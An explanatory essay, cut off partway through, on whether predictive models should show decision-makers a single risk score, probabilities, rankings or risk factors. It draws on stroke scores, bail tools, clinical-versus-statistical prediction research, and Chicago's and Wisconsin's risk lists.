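# Risk Scores or Risk Factors: What a Predictive Model Should Show the Person Who Decides

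## What a model can show the person who decides

A risk score is a single number that summarises a statistical model's estimate of how likely an outcome is for a particular person or case. Doctors use risk scores to judge who might have a stroke, judges see them when they set bail, and lenders use them to predict who will repay. The practice is about a century old. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces it at least as far back as Burgess's work in criminal justice, which scored parole candidates from 0 to 21 points and converted the total into a chance of "making good".

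A model's designers can show risk factors instead of a score. These are findings about the case that bear on the outcome and lie between the raw data and the final judgement, such as an earlier stroke or an earlier conviction. The designers can also rank cases, suggest an action, or combine several of these outputs on one page. The same model can underlie every version, but the versions differ in how much of the model's work they show the person deciding. Researchers disagree about which version leads to better decisions.

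### From data to decision

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes in symbols how criminal courts get from a case to a decision. X represents the recorded characteristics of the case, such as age, charges and criminal history. The model uses these to make a prediction, f(X). The judge also makes a prediction, g(X, U, ε), where U represents facts about the case that the model doesn't have and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. The judge then makes a decision, D, which may or may not follow either prediction.

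U is private information, meaning predictive knowledge that the user has and the model does not use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. In this scheme remorse counts as information and demeanour as noise, but a judge who watches a defendant for ten minutes may well struggle to tell them apart.

Private information is one reason institutions leave the final decision to a person. Another is that the decision depends on more than the prediction. A judge may care about deterrence or retribution, which a forecast of rearrest doesn't measure, and a doctor who prescribes a drug for blood clots has to weigh the bleeding it can cause.

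EU law points in the same direction. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court considered the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and passes the number on. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the court held that calculating the number is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A bank clerk who just follows the score does not make the decision a human one. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems. The Commission has proposed moving the starting date of that requirement, according to the law firm Kennedys in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by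 Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems in the act's Annex III.

### Two patients with a score of 2

Atrial fibrillation is a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (Gage, Waterman and colleagues, 2001) proposed estimating that risk with a points score called CHADS2, after the initials of its factors. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension (high blood pressure), age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for a past stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that clears by itself). The score merged two earlier schemes. Japan's *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* traces the five factors to patients in older drug trials who received no anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots).

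Gage and colleagues then tested the score on 1,733 Medicare patients who had left hospital without a prescription for the anticoagulant warfarin. Over 2,121 patient-years, 94 were readmitted with a stroke. The stroke rate rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each point, from 1.9 per 100 patient-years at a score of 0 to 4.0 at a score of 2 and 18.2 at a score of 6.

CHADS2 is a good illustration because anyone can calculate it by hand, but it is out of date for medical use. CHA2DS2-VASc, proposed in 2010, added vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex, and the 2024 European guidelines removed sex (Saito, Tateishi and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*).

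Two 70-year-old men with atrial fibrillation both score 2. One has had a stroke and has no other factor on the list, and the other has hypertension and diabetes.

| Format | The man with a past stroke | The man with hypertension and diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 out of 6 | 2 out of 6 |
| Probability | about 4% a year, untreated | about 4% a year, untreated |
| Category | high risk | high risk |
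| Place in a ranking | above about 55% of patients, tied | above about 55% of patients, tied |
| List of factors | past stroke | hypertension, diabetes |
| Recommendation | oral anticoagulant | oral anticoagulant |

The two men differ in only one row. (The revised scores would not separate them either: each man would gain a point for his age and move up to 3.)

The bare score ranks patients by risk and lets a doctor check the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. A patient who scores 2 out of 6 has less than a quarter of the stroke rate of a patient who scores 6, even though the score is a third as high.

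A probability shows the size of the risk, which a doctor needs to compare the danger of a stroke with the danger of a bleed. The Japanese guideline notes that doctors often rely on the 2001 rates when seeking patients' informed consent. But a percentage looks more exact than it is. With 1,733 patients spread over seven scores, the 95% confidence interval for the rate at a score of 2 runs from 3.1 to 5.1.

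The category comes from *Validation of risk stratification schemes for predicting stroke and thromboembolism* (Olesen, Lip and colleagues, 2011), which classed a score of 0 as low risk, 1 as intermediate and 2 or more as high. A patient with a 4% annual risk and one with an 18% risk are therefore both labelled high risk. Words and colours also have connotations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that American courts use in bail decisions. Its decision chart used to mark the higher-risk designations in red, even though the absolute risk at high scores was low. The current chart uses shades of green.

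A model can rank patients by risk, which may be all that a clinic with too few appointments needs. Of the 73,538 Danish patients in Olesen and colleagues' study, 40,136 scored 0 or 1, so a patient who scores 2 ranks above about 55% of them. The same patient would rank lower in a sicker group without being any healthier.

The list of factors is the only format that separates the two men. It leaves out the weights, so the reader has to know that a past stroke is much worse than hypertension with diabetes. Olesen and colleagues studied Danish patients who were not taking warfarin or a similar drug at the start, and found that the risk at any given score depended on which factors made it up. After adjustment for antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, patients with a past clot (a category that includes strokes) had 8.9 times the one-year risk of patients who scored 0, while patients with diabetes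 and hypertension had 1.6 times the risk. At ten years the figures were 5.9 and 2.1. Hospitals may have entered some old strokes in the register again as new ones, which would inflate the figures for past clots, but double entry would have to be very common to explain such a wide gap.

A better score would also separate the two men, so their case doesn't show that factors are better than scores. CHADS2 gives them the same total because it uses small whole-number points. A score that gave a past stroke four or five points would separate them. It is harder to say what a list of factors adds once the score is as good as the data allow.

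A recommendation is the output closest to a decision, and it leaves out the most information. UC San Diego Health's *Stroke Risk Assessment (CHADS2, CHA2DS2-VASc)* recommends an oral anticoagulant at any score of 2 or more, but adds that doctors should always assess the risk of bleeding as well. Choosing an action requires information that the score does not contain. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that people read a high risk score as advice to intervene, although it predicts only what will happen if nobody intervenes and doesn't show whether intervening would help. They divide defendants into those who would not reoffend with or without cash bail, those whom bail would keep from reoffending, those whom it would cause to reoffend, and those who would reoffend regardless. A defendant with a high risk of rearrest without bail could belong to the second group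 or the last.

The Danish data show the same problem in medicine. Patients with a CHADS2 score of 1 had 4.75 clots per 100 person-years without warfarin-type drugs and 2.27 with them. Patients with a score of 0 on the newer CHA2DS2-VASc had 0.78 without the drugs and 0.81 with them, so the drugs appeared to give them no benefit. Doctors chose who got the drugs, so these figures don't isolate the drugs' effect, but a recommendation has to be based on figures like these.

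Real systems usually mix the formats. The PSA printout, as Imai and colleagues describe it, shows three scores, the values of nine inputs, the events in the defendant's history that those values are based on, and a recommendation that depends on local policy. *From Risk Prediction Models to Risk Assessment Service* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical medical risk report as containing a score, a risk level, the risk factors and an intervention.

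### Four things called a factor

Writers on this subject use "factor" to mean at least four different things, and some of the arguments about showing factors come from mixing them up.

The simplest thing a model can show is an input, which is any recorded fact the model used. The PSA's nine inputs are age and eight items of criminal history. Xia and colleagues use "risk factor" only for an attribute that raises a particular person's risk. For example, a heart-disease model may use diabetes status as an input for everyone, but diabetes is a risk factor only for people who have it.

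A factor contribution is the part of a score that an explanation method attributes to one input. CHADS2 needs no such method because its points are the contributions. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents this as a main advantage of point scores, since a person can see directly how each input affects the prediction. A model with thousands of interacting terms has no table of points, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing its output among the inputs. In both cases, the contributions describe the model. For example, CHADS2 gives a past stroke as many points as hypertension and diabetes combined, regardless of patients' outcomes in Denmark.

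Some factors are themselves predictions. Olesen and colleagues had no blood-pressure readings, so they counted patients as hypertensive if they had prescriptions for at least two classes of blood-pressure drug. When researchers compared that rule with the survey answers of 14,994 people, it was correct for about 80% of those it identified as hypertensive. A doctor who sees "hypertension" on a list can't know that it was inferred, or that about one in five such inferences is wrong, unless the display includes that information. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from those concepts alone, so all of its factors are predictions.

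Some factors are changeable, meaning that they are causes someone could alter. A doctor can treat hypertension but can't undo a past stroke, so the list suggests a treatment for the second man that it doesn't suggest for the first. Saito and colleagues describe guidelines that use HAS-BLED, a score for the risk of bleeding, in this way. When the score is high, the doctor should look for bleeding risks that can be fixed rather than rule out an anticoagulant.

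An input can predict an outcome even if changing the input wouldn't change the outcome. Xia and colleagues describe JBS3, a heart disease calculator in which the user can change a smoker's entry to "I quit" and see the ten-year risk fall. That fall is trustworthy only if the model captures the effect of quitting, and not just the difference between smokers and non-smokers. Under the Danish definition of hypertension, a doctor who treated the condition properly would even have raised the patient's score, because the patient got the point for being prescribed a second class of blood-pressure drug.

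### Calibration, thresholds and errors

A model is calibrated if about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% have the outcome, and likewise for other scores. A model that is calibrated in one population may not be in another. *A New Risk Scheme to Predict Ischemic Stroke and Other Thromboembolism* includes a cohort of 25,306 patients who had strokes or other clots at a rate of 1.9% a year while off warfarin. The 2001 table gives the same rate for patients with no risk factors. The table therefore overstated the cohort's risk, unless none of the patients had heart failure, hypertension, diabetes or a past stroke, and none was 75 or older. Even when a model's percentages are wrong for a new population, its scores may still rank patients in the right order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies in criminal justice publish any measure of calibration.

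Even perfect calibration only makes predictions accurate on average across a group. A risk of 4% can be the correct average for everyone who scores 2, but much too low for the man with the stroke and too high for the man without one.

To turn a probability into a category or an action, someone has to set a threshold, the level at which a case counts as high risk. Every threshold produces both false alarms, which are cases at or above it that would not have had the outcome, and misses, which are cases below it that do. Suppose a clinic treats everyone who scores 2 or more. On the 2001 rates, about 4 of every 100 patients at exactly 2 would have had a stroke within the year, so the clinic gives the other 96 a drug that can cause bleeding and that they did not need that year. Of every 100 patients who score 1, about 3 have a stroke and go untreated. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 1, it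 treats those 3 but adds about 97 false alarms.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, and more data on stroke rates won't settle it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts, where it is a normative question whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and whether the line should be lower for violent crime. The output format determines who answers these questions. A judge who sees a probability has to decide how much risk is too much, but a designer has already decided that for a judge who sees the words "high risk".

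### Where the disagreements lie

Supporters of showing a single number argue that it already reflects everything the model found in the data, and that people shown the risk factors instead will weigh them worse than the model did. This is most convincing when the user knows nothing that the model doesn't, and is disputed when the user has private information. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that a person who sees the relevant features, instead of just a prediction, can combine them with what they know privately. Suppose the second man's doctor knows that his diabetes was a brief episode during a course of steroids. The doctor can discount the diabetes if the screen lists it, but can't tell from a figure of 4% whether the episode was counted.

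The same paper assumes that the decision-maker can take in only a few features, so someone has to choose which ones to show. How many factors a busy person can use is an empirical question, as is whether to show the factors that moved the score most or those the person can check or change.

A tool can show both the score and the factors, but people may read the score and skip the rest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* raises a related worry, that professionals used to judging for themselves which information matters may do less of this once they have a decision aid. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. Most researchers treat the user as accepting or rejecting a recommendation, but Sivaraman and Tong's team treat the screen as a set of separate cues, such as an unusual feature of the case or what other doctors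 did. They watched 25 physicians use different combinations of cues on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that different cues influenced the physicians' reasoning in different ways.

Format may also matter less than either side thinks. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the evidence, risk assessments have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. If judges mostly ignore the assessments, their format can't do much good or harm.

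The highest-stakes disagreement is about cases in which the model is wrong. A doctor who sees "past stroke" listed as a risk factor for a patient who never had one can catch the mistake, but couldn't catch it from a score of 2 alone. However, a wrong prediction may be harder to doubt when it comes with two or three plausible reasons.

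## The case for one number, and for rankings made from it

Supporters of the single number start from the many studies in which psychologists have compared an expert's predictions with a formula's, using the same facts about the same cases. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed the early studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that the formulas were usually right more often. He used "clinical prediction" to mean weighing the facts in one's head and "statistical prediction" to mean combining them with a formula. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, looked for a study in which clinical judgement had done better from the same recorded facts, and found none.

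*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about as accurate as people in most of the others. Grove and Meehl had already reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that formulas were almost always at least as good. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found that formulas were only somewhat more accurate.

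So the difference is modest, but it nearly always favors the formula, and a formula costs very little to run. These contests compare formulas with people working alone, though, so they don't show what happens when people see the formula's answer and then decide for themselves. The case for displaying one number therefore needs a further step beyond Meehl's result. If people are bad at combining facts, a screen that only lists the facts leaves readers to do the part they are bad at.

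The formula also has to be good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the PSA, an American bail score, misclassified more defendants and raised more false alarms than judges did on their own. The judges could also draw on information that the score lacked.

### Why people combine good information badly

Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what information to look for and recording it, but much worse at combining it into a prediction. His best example is a study by Einhorn (1972) of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined the patients' biopsies, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, and the overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long they lived. But the features the doctors had coded did predict survival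 time once Einhorn put them into a regression, a standard method of finding the weights that best fit past data.

Facts are hard to combine partly because they come in different units. Dawes compares two applicants to graduate school, one with an entrance test score of 750 and a college grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Most people agree that better grades should make up for a worse test score. But few know how widely each measure varies among applicants or how well it predicts success, so they have to guess how many test points a given difference in grades is worth, and may guess differently for the next pair.

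Researchers can show how much that inconsistency hurts an expert's predictions by building a formula that imitates the expert. They take the expert's past predictions, work out what weights the expert seems to have used, and apply those weights to every case. The formula uses no information that the expert lacked, but it always gives the same answer to the same facts, and it usually predicts better than the expert. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan then tried weights that were random except that each factor counted in the right direction, with 10,000 sets for each study. They also tried giving every factor the same weight, after putting all the factors on a common scale. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

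| Task | People | Formula imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

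The imitations predicted better than the experts because they were consistent, not because the experts had chosen their weights wisely, since random weights did about as well as the imitations or better. The exact weights matter little if each variable counts in the right direction. For example, when X and Y are unrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of .80. Dawes therefore defends "improper" models, whose weights nobody has optimised, and he and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...".

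These figures are averages over many cases. A formula with crude weights can still give two very different people the same total, as CHADS2 does with the two men in the first section. The .19 in the last row is uncertain because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students in that study.

A dean dismissed figures like those in the last row. The formula's correlation with later ratings was about .4 and the admissions committee's was about .2, and the dean wrote, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation in students' success was better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone thought the other 84% was predictable at all. That is a fair argument for choosing the formula over the committee, but it doesn't help the many applicants whom a formula with a correlation of .4 will rank wrongly.

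Bail judges show a similar inconsistency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained an algorithm on cases that courts had assigned to judges at random. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. They were often lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. As in Dawes's studies, a model that imitated the judges did better than the judges themselves. In simulations, following the algorithm's own predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. These estimates depend partly on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe.

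### When to act on a probability

A calibrated probability has another advantage over a list of factors, which is that a simple rule turns it into a decision. Let p be the probability that the case has the outcome. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing in this scheme. Then:

- Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F.
- Not acting has an expected cost of p × M.

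Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, and rearranging gives the rule:

**act when p > F / (F + M)**

Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4. The threshold for acting is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. For a case at 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 from acting and 1.2 from not acting, so it's better to act. At 10%, the expected losses are 0.9 and 0.4, so it's better not to act.

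The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how bad each kind of error is taken to be. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, give the example of a method for spotting problem police officers that used a threshold of 50%. Anyone who accepts that threshold is treating a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad. They add that the threshold should depend on what happens to the people who score above it. A false alarm matters far more if it leads to something invasive than if it leads to a cheap and harmless service.

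M is the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the whole harm of the outcome. If a treatment works less well than its designers hoped, so that M is 2 instead of 4, the threshold rises to a third. A risk score doesn't measure M. The rule also depends on p being right. If the model estimates 20% when the true risk is 8%, a user who follows the rule carefully will act on the wrong people.

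The rule separates the factual question from the question of values. Ustun and Rudin point out in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that users of a risk score can choose their threshold after the model is in use. Two hospitals that disagree about how bad a false alarm is can therefore use the same score.

Dawes describes a dispute that began in 1974, when the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the two questions by asking the policymakers what a bullet should do and asking the experts only to rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker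 than the existing one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learns that the professor has just broken a leg would be foolish to stick to 90%. The formula has no term for broken legs because they were too rare in the data, and every formula leaves out something like this.

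Meehl and Dawes accepted the example but replied that people find too many broken legs. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right, and a clinician reverses 10 of them. If the clinician chooses cases no better than chance, the formula was right in about 8 of the 10. The reversals spoil those 8 and correct 2, so the total falls from 80 to 74. To break even, the clinician has to pick out cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, although it is wrong only a fifth of the time overall. A real broken leg easily meets that standard because it is unmistakable and almost settles the outcome by itself, but a hunch about someone's attitude probably doesn't.

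Research on bail gives some idea of which exceptions are real. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who could overrule an algorithm, and found that some of them beat it. Those judges were less likely than the others to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, presumably because they took it for a real exception, though it doesn't predict misconduct especially well. With so few judges this is only suggestive, but it fits both Meehl's objection that some people can spot real exceptions and the reply that others mostly make things worse.

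People also judge a formula's mistakes more severely than their own. A formula for telling psychosis from neurosis had outperformed all 29 clinicians who tried the same task, but a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using it because it made obvious errors. The clinicians made errors too, but had no reason to record them. Dawes suggested that doubters write down their predictions in advance and count how many come true. An institution that allows staff to overrule a score could likewise record every override and count how many turn out to be right.

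### Ranking when there are too few places

The threshold rule works only if the institution can act on every case above the line, and often it can't. Dawes points out that a graduate school with k places has to find the best k applicants, and that it needs only an accurate ranking to do so. The same is true of a clinic with 50 appointments or a school with one counsellor.

Choosing the k cases with the highest scores finds the most true cases, on average, that the score allows. This is because the expected number of true cases in a group is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a school has two places on a tutoring scheme and four candidates, whose risks of dropping out are 60%, 40%, 30% and 10%. Choosing the first two gives an expected 1.0 future dropouts (0.6 + 0.4), and replacing either of them with one of the others lowers that sum. This holds even if the percentages are wrong, as long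 as their order is right.

But finding the most true cases doesn't always do the most good. Suppose a scheme has 100 places. One group of pupils has a 60% risk of dropping out, which the scheme would lower to 55%. Another group has a 30% risk, which the scheme would lower to 15%. If the school ranks by risk, it fills the places from the first group, reaches 60 future dropouts and keeps 5 of them from dropping out. If it chose the second group instead, it would reach only 30 future dropouts but keep 15 of them in school. To identify the second group, the school needs an estimate of how much the scheme helps each kind of pupil.

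A clinic's capacity also sets a threshold, even if nobody chose one. If the clinic has 50 appointments and the 50th patient on the list has a 35% risk, its threshold is about 35%, regardless of how harmful it considers each of the two errors. If the threshold rule gives 20%, the clinic should also see the patients between 20% and 35% but can't, and a ranked list without probabilities doesn't show this shortage.

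### What a decile or a label can hide

Designers often simplify a ranking by dividing it into ten equal groups, or deciles. A patient's decile, like any other rank, depends on who else is in the group. Suppose two clinics have 1,000 patients each. At the first, 50 patients will have a stroke within some period, including 15 of the 100 in the top decile. At the second, where patients are sicker, 300 will have a stroke, including 60 of the 100 in the top decile. A patient in the top decile therefore has a 15% risk at the first clinic and a 60% risk at the second. With the threshold at 20%, the second clinic should treat everyone in its top decile, but the first shouldn't treat a patient just for being in it.

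Labels such as "level 5" or "high risk" cause a related problem. According to *Requirement 4*, part of Partnership on AI's guidance on risk assessment in criminal justice, a judge may naturally assume that numbered categories are equally wide, measure absolute risk, and together cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. On a five-point scale, level 5 would then mean a risk of more than 80%. But in the Pretrial Risk Assessment tool (PTRA), which has five levels, only 35% of defendants at the top level missed court or were rearrested before trial. Measured separately, the risks of missing court and of rearrest were each within 20% at every level, the range a judge would expect for level 1.

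Colorado's bail tool has categories of very unequal width. The lowest covers scores from 0 to 17 and the highest covers 51 to 82. In the highest category, 51% of defendants still came to court. These figures show how wrong a judge would be to take the categories at face value, but not how many judges do so. Partnership on AI calls for studies of real users to find out.

A supporter of the single number can accept all of this, because it counts against deciles and labels but not probabilities. A judge who sees "35%" can't mistake it for 80%. The number would still have to be calibrated for the court that uses it.

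### Chicago's list

In March 2013 the Chicago police gave their district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people they considered at highest risk of gun violence. Saunders and colleagues evaluated its first year. The list came from a simple model that counted how many of the people someone had been arrested with later became homicide victims, and how many such victims were one step further away in the same network of arrests. The police then reviewed the ranking and changed some of the names, so the list wasn't strictly the top 426 scores.

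Chicago's list included few of the people it was meant to identify. The city had 405 homicides in the following year, and 3 of the victims were on the list. People on the list were at higher risk, since 0.7% of them were killed that year, compared with about 0.4% of the 17,754 people who had some link to a homicide victim. According to the model's developers, a later version did much better, and 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

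Better predictions might not have helped much in 2013, because the commanders had no specific instructions on what to do with the names. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at police management meetings, and in more than two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. In most districts, police did no more than contact the people on it. Compared with similar people who weren't listed, those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is very uncertain because only 9 of them were. The police explained the difference by saying that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

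A list meant to protect likely victims had become a list of likely culprits. Its format made that easy because a high rank could mean that someone was likely to shoot people or likely to be shot, and officers would need to respond differently to each. The developers later added specific risk factors beside the names to help officers choose a response. So even someone who accepts everything Dawes wrote about combining factors has a reason to show them, since officers could have left the prediction to the model but still needed the factors to choose an action.

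### Wisconsin's list

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, on a much larger scale and with a much better model. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. Schools received a list of their pupils, each marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). About 11% of pupils were marked red.

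*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these predictions with whether about 215,000 pupils graduated on time. The categories separated pupils well, with on-time graduation rates of nearly 97% for low risk, 83% for moderate risk and under 70% for high risk. The probabilities behind the categories consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. But pupils with higher scores still graduated more often, so the error did little harm to a ranking of the whole state.

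The model exaggerated every pupil's risk, and did so more for White pupils, so its errors did more harm when schools compared pupils from different groups. White pupils with a predicted chance of graduating of about 35% and non-White pupils with a predicted chance of about 60% graduated at the same rate, 80%. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally. Non-White pupils were at a disadvantage because their predictions were closer to the truth. An accurate ranking of the whole population can therefore be unfair between two groups within it. Perdomo and colleagues could find and measure this error because the state had recorded a number for every pupil, which made the predictions checkable in a way that counsellors' unrecorded impressions would not have been.

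The study tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils are almost alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would suggest that the label made a difference. The estimated effect of the high-risk label was an increase of about 5 percentage points in the chance of graduating, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect could have been zero.

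They then asked whether the state needed scores for individual pupils at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as its size and the local median income, and tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11% of pupils the full model ranked most at risk, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of the 11% the school-level model ranked most at risk. Each group has about 4,400 pupils, and the full model's includes roughly 300 more pupils who didn't graduate. But if help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group would produce about 220 extra graduates.

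That conclusion depends on the assumption that help adds the same 5 points for everyone. If help instead got one in eight would-be dropouts to graduate, the full model's group would yield about 215 extra graduates and the group picked by school about 175. The pupils picked by school had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues think they may respond better to help, which would favor targeting by school. Targeting by school also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model, but the school-level model didn't pick them.

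Nobody can settle this from the state's records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state never systematically collected data on what schools did for the pupils they had flagged, and gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores. Without those data, the state could rank pupils by risk but not by how much they would benefit. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions about whole schools were "much more actionable", because a state can send money and staff to a school. When Perdomo and colleagues presented the study at a conference in June 2025, they still questioned the value of individual predictions in places as unequal as Wisconsin, where five schools produce a tenth of all dropouts. They warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

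### Passing a shortlist to a person

A ranking can also give the person and the model separate parts of the same decision. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, study an algorithm that narrows n options to a shortlist of k, from which a person picks one. A doctor choosing between possible diagnoses might use such a tool. If k is 1, the algorithm makes the decision alone, and if k equals n, the person does. They examine whether a shortlist of intermediate length can lead to better choices than either would make alone.

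They prove that a person choosing from an algorithm's shortlist can do better than either would alone, even when the two are equally accurate. In their model, each ranks the options roughly correctly but with random errors, and small errors are more likely than large ones. Suppose there are three options, and the person and the algorithm would each pick the best one 57% of the time alone. The algorithm puts the best option in its top two about 86% of the time. If the person chooses between those two, the model gives a 60% chance of ending up with the best option. This small gain comes entirely from the person and the algorithm making different mistakes. The algorithm often removes an option the person would have wrongly chosen, and the person often corrects the algorithm's order.

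The gain disappears if the person's mistakes follow the algorithm's. Donahue and colleagues also model a person who is anchored, meaning that seeing the algorithm's order pulls their own ranking towards it. In that case, working together is always strictly worse. This result comes from mathematics and simulations, not an experiment on doctors, and it assumes that the person can't choose anything outside the shortlist. It still suggests an easy precaution: show the shortlisted options in random order and without their scores. The designer gives up some of the information in the scores to get an independent second opinion.

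## The case for showing factors and leaving the judgement to the person

Meehl compared how well people and formulas predict. A hospital that holds a violent patient also has to make the violence less likely, and an accurate prediction may be little help with that. In *Prediction Versus Management Models Relevant to Risk Assessment*, the American psychologist Heilbrun (1997) separated the two tasks. Most research on violence had tried to predict who would be violent. Heilbrun argued that some legal decisions require the most accurate prediction possible, while others require information about how to reduce the risk. An expert should therefore find out which kind of decision the court faces before choosing what to report.

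Dvoskin and Heilbrun (2001), in *Risk Assessment and Release Decision-Making*, give an example of the first sort of decision. Before the early 1980s, Virginia kept people acquitted by reason of insanity in a maximum-security hospital until staff predicted they would be safe, and then released them outright. When release is the only decision, the accuracy of the prediction is all that matters, and Dvoskin and Heilbrun accept that it would be hard to argue against using a formula alone. A court deciding once whether to detain someone needs a probability it can compare with a threshold.

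Most American forensic hospitals had given up this approach by 2001 and were releasing patients in stages, such as escorted walks, then weekends at home, then a supervised flat. At each stage, staff decide how closely to watch the patient, where he should live and what treatment he needs. A score based on his age and criminal record does not help with any of these decisions, and three years of successful treatment will barely change it. Dvoskin and Heilbrun worry that people will read such a score as "once high risk, always high risk", although its designers never meant it to measure change.

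They recommend a different report for each task. For a prediction, the expert should give a category or a statement of the form "x% likely to do y within period z". For management, the expert should list the risk factors that apply to this person and an intervention for each. But they don't want experts to adjust the number. If a statistical tool puts someone's risk above average, an expert can add as context that he has access to a weapon or a victim, or that he has a job and is in treatment, but the classification stays the same. So Heilbrun's distinction supports showing factors when the decision calls for them, but gives only limited support for trusting people to combine them.

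### How structured professional judgement works

Structured professional judgement goes further by having the assessor rate a fixed set of risk factors and then judge the overall risk without adding up points. The best-known version for violence is the HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20). *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* cites a survey in which 90% of the UK's medium secure units reported using tools of this type.

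*The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) describes the seven steps of the current HCR-20, which dates from 2013. Suppose a hospital is assessing a man who attacked his neighbour. He was drinking heavily at the time, had stopped taking his medication, and believed the neighbour was poisoning him.

1. **Gather information.** The assessor interviews him, reads his records and talks to the staff who know him.
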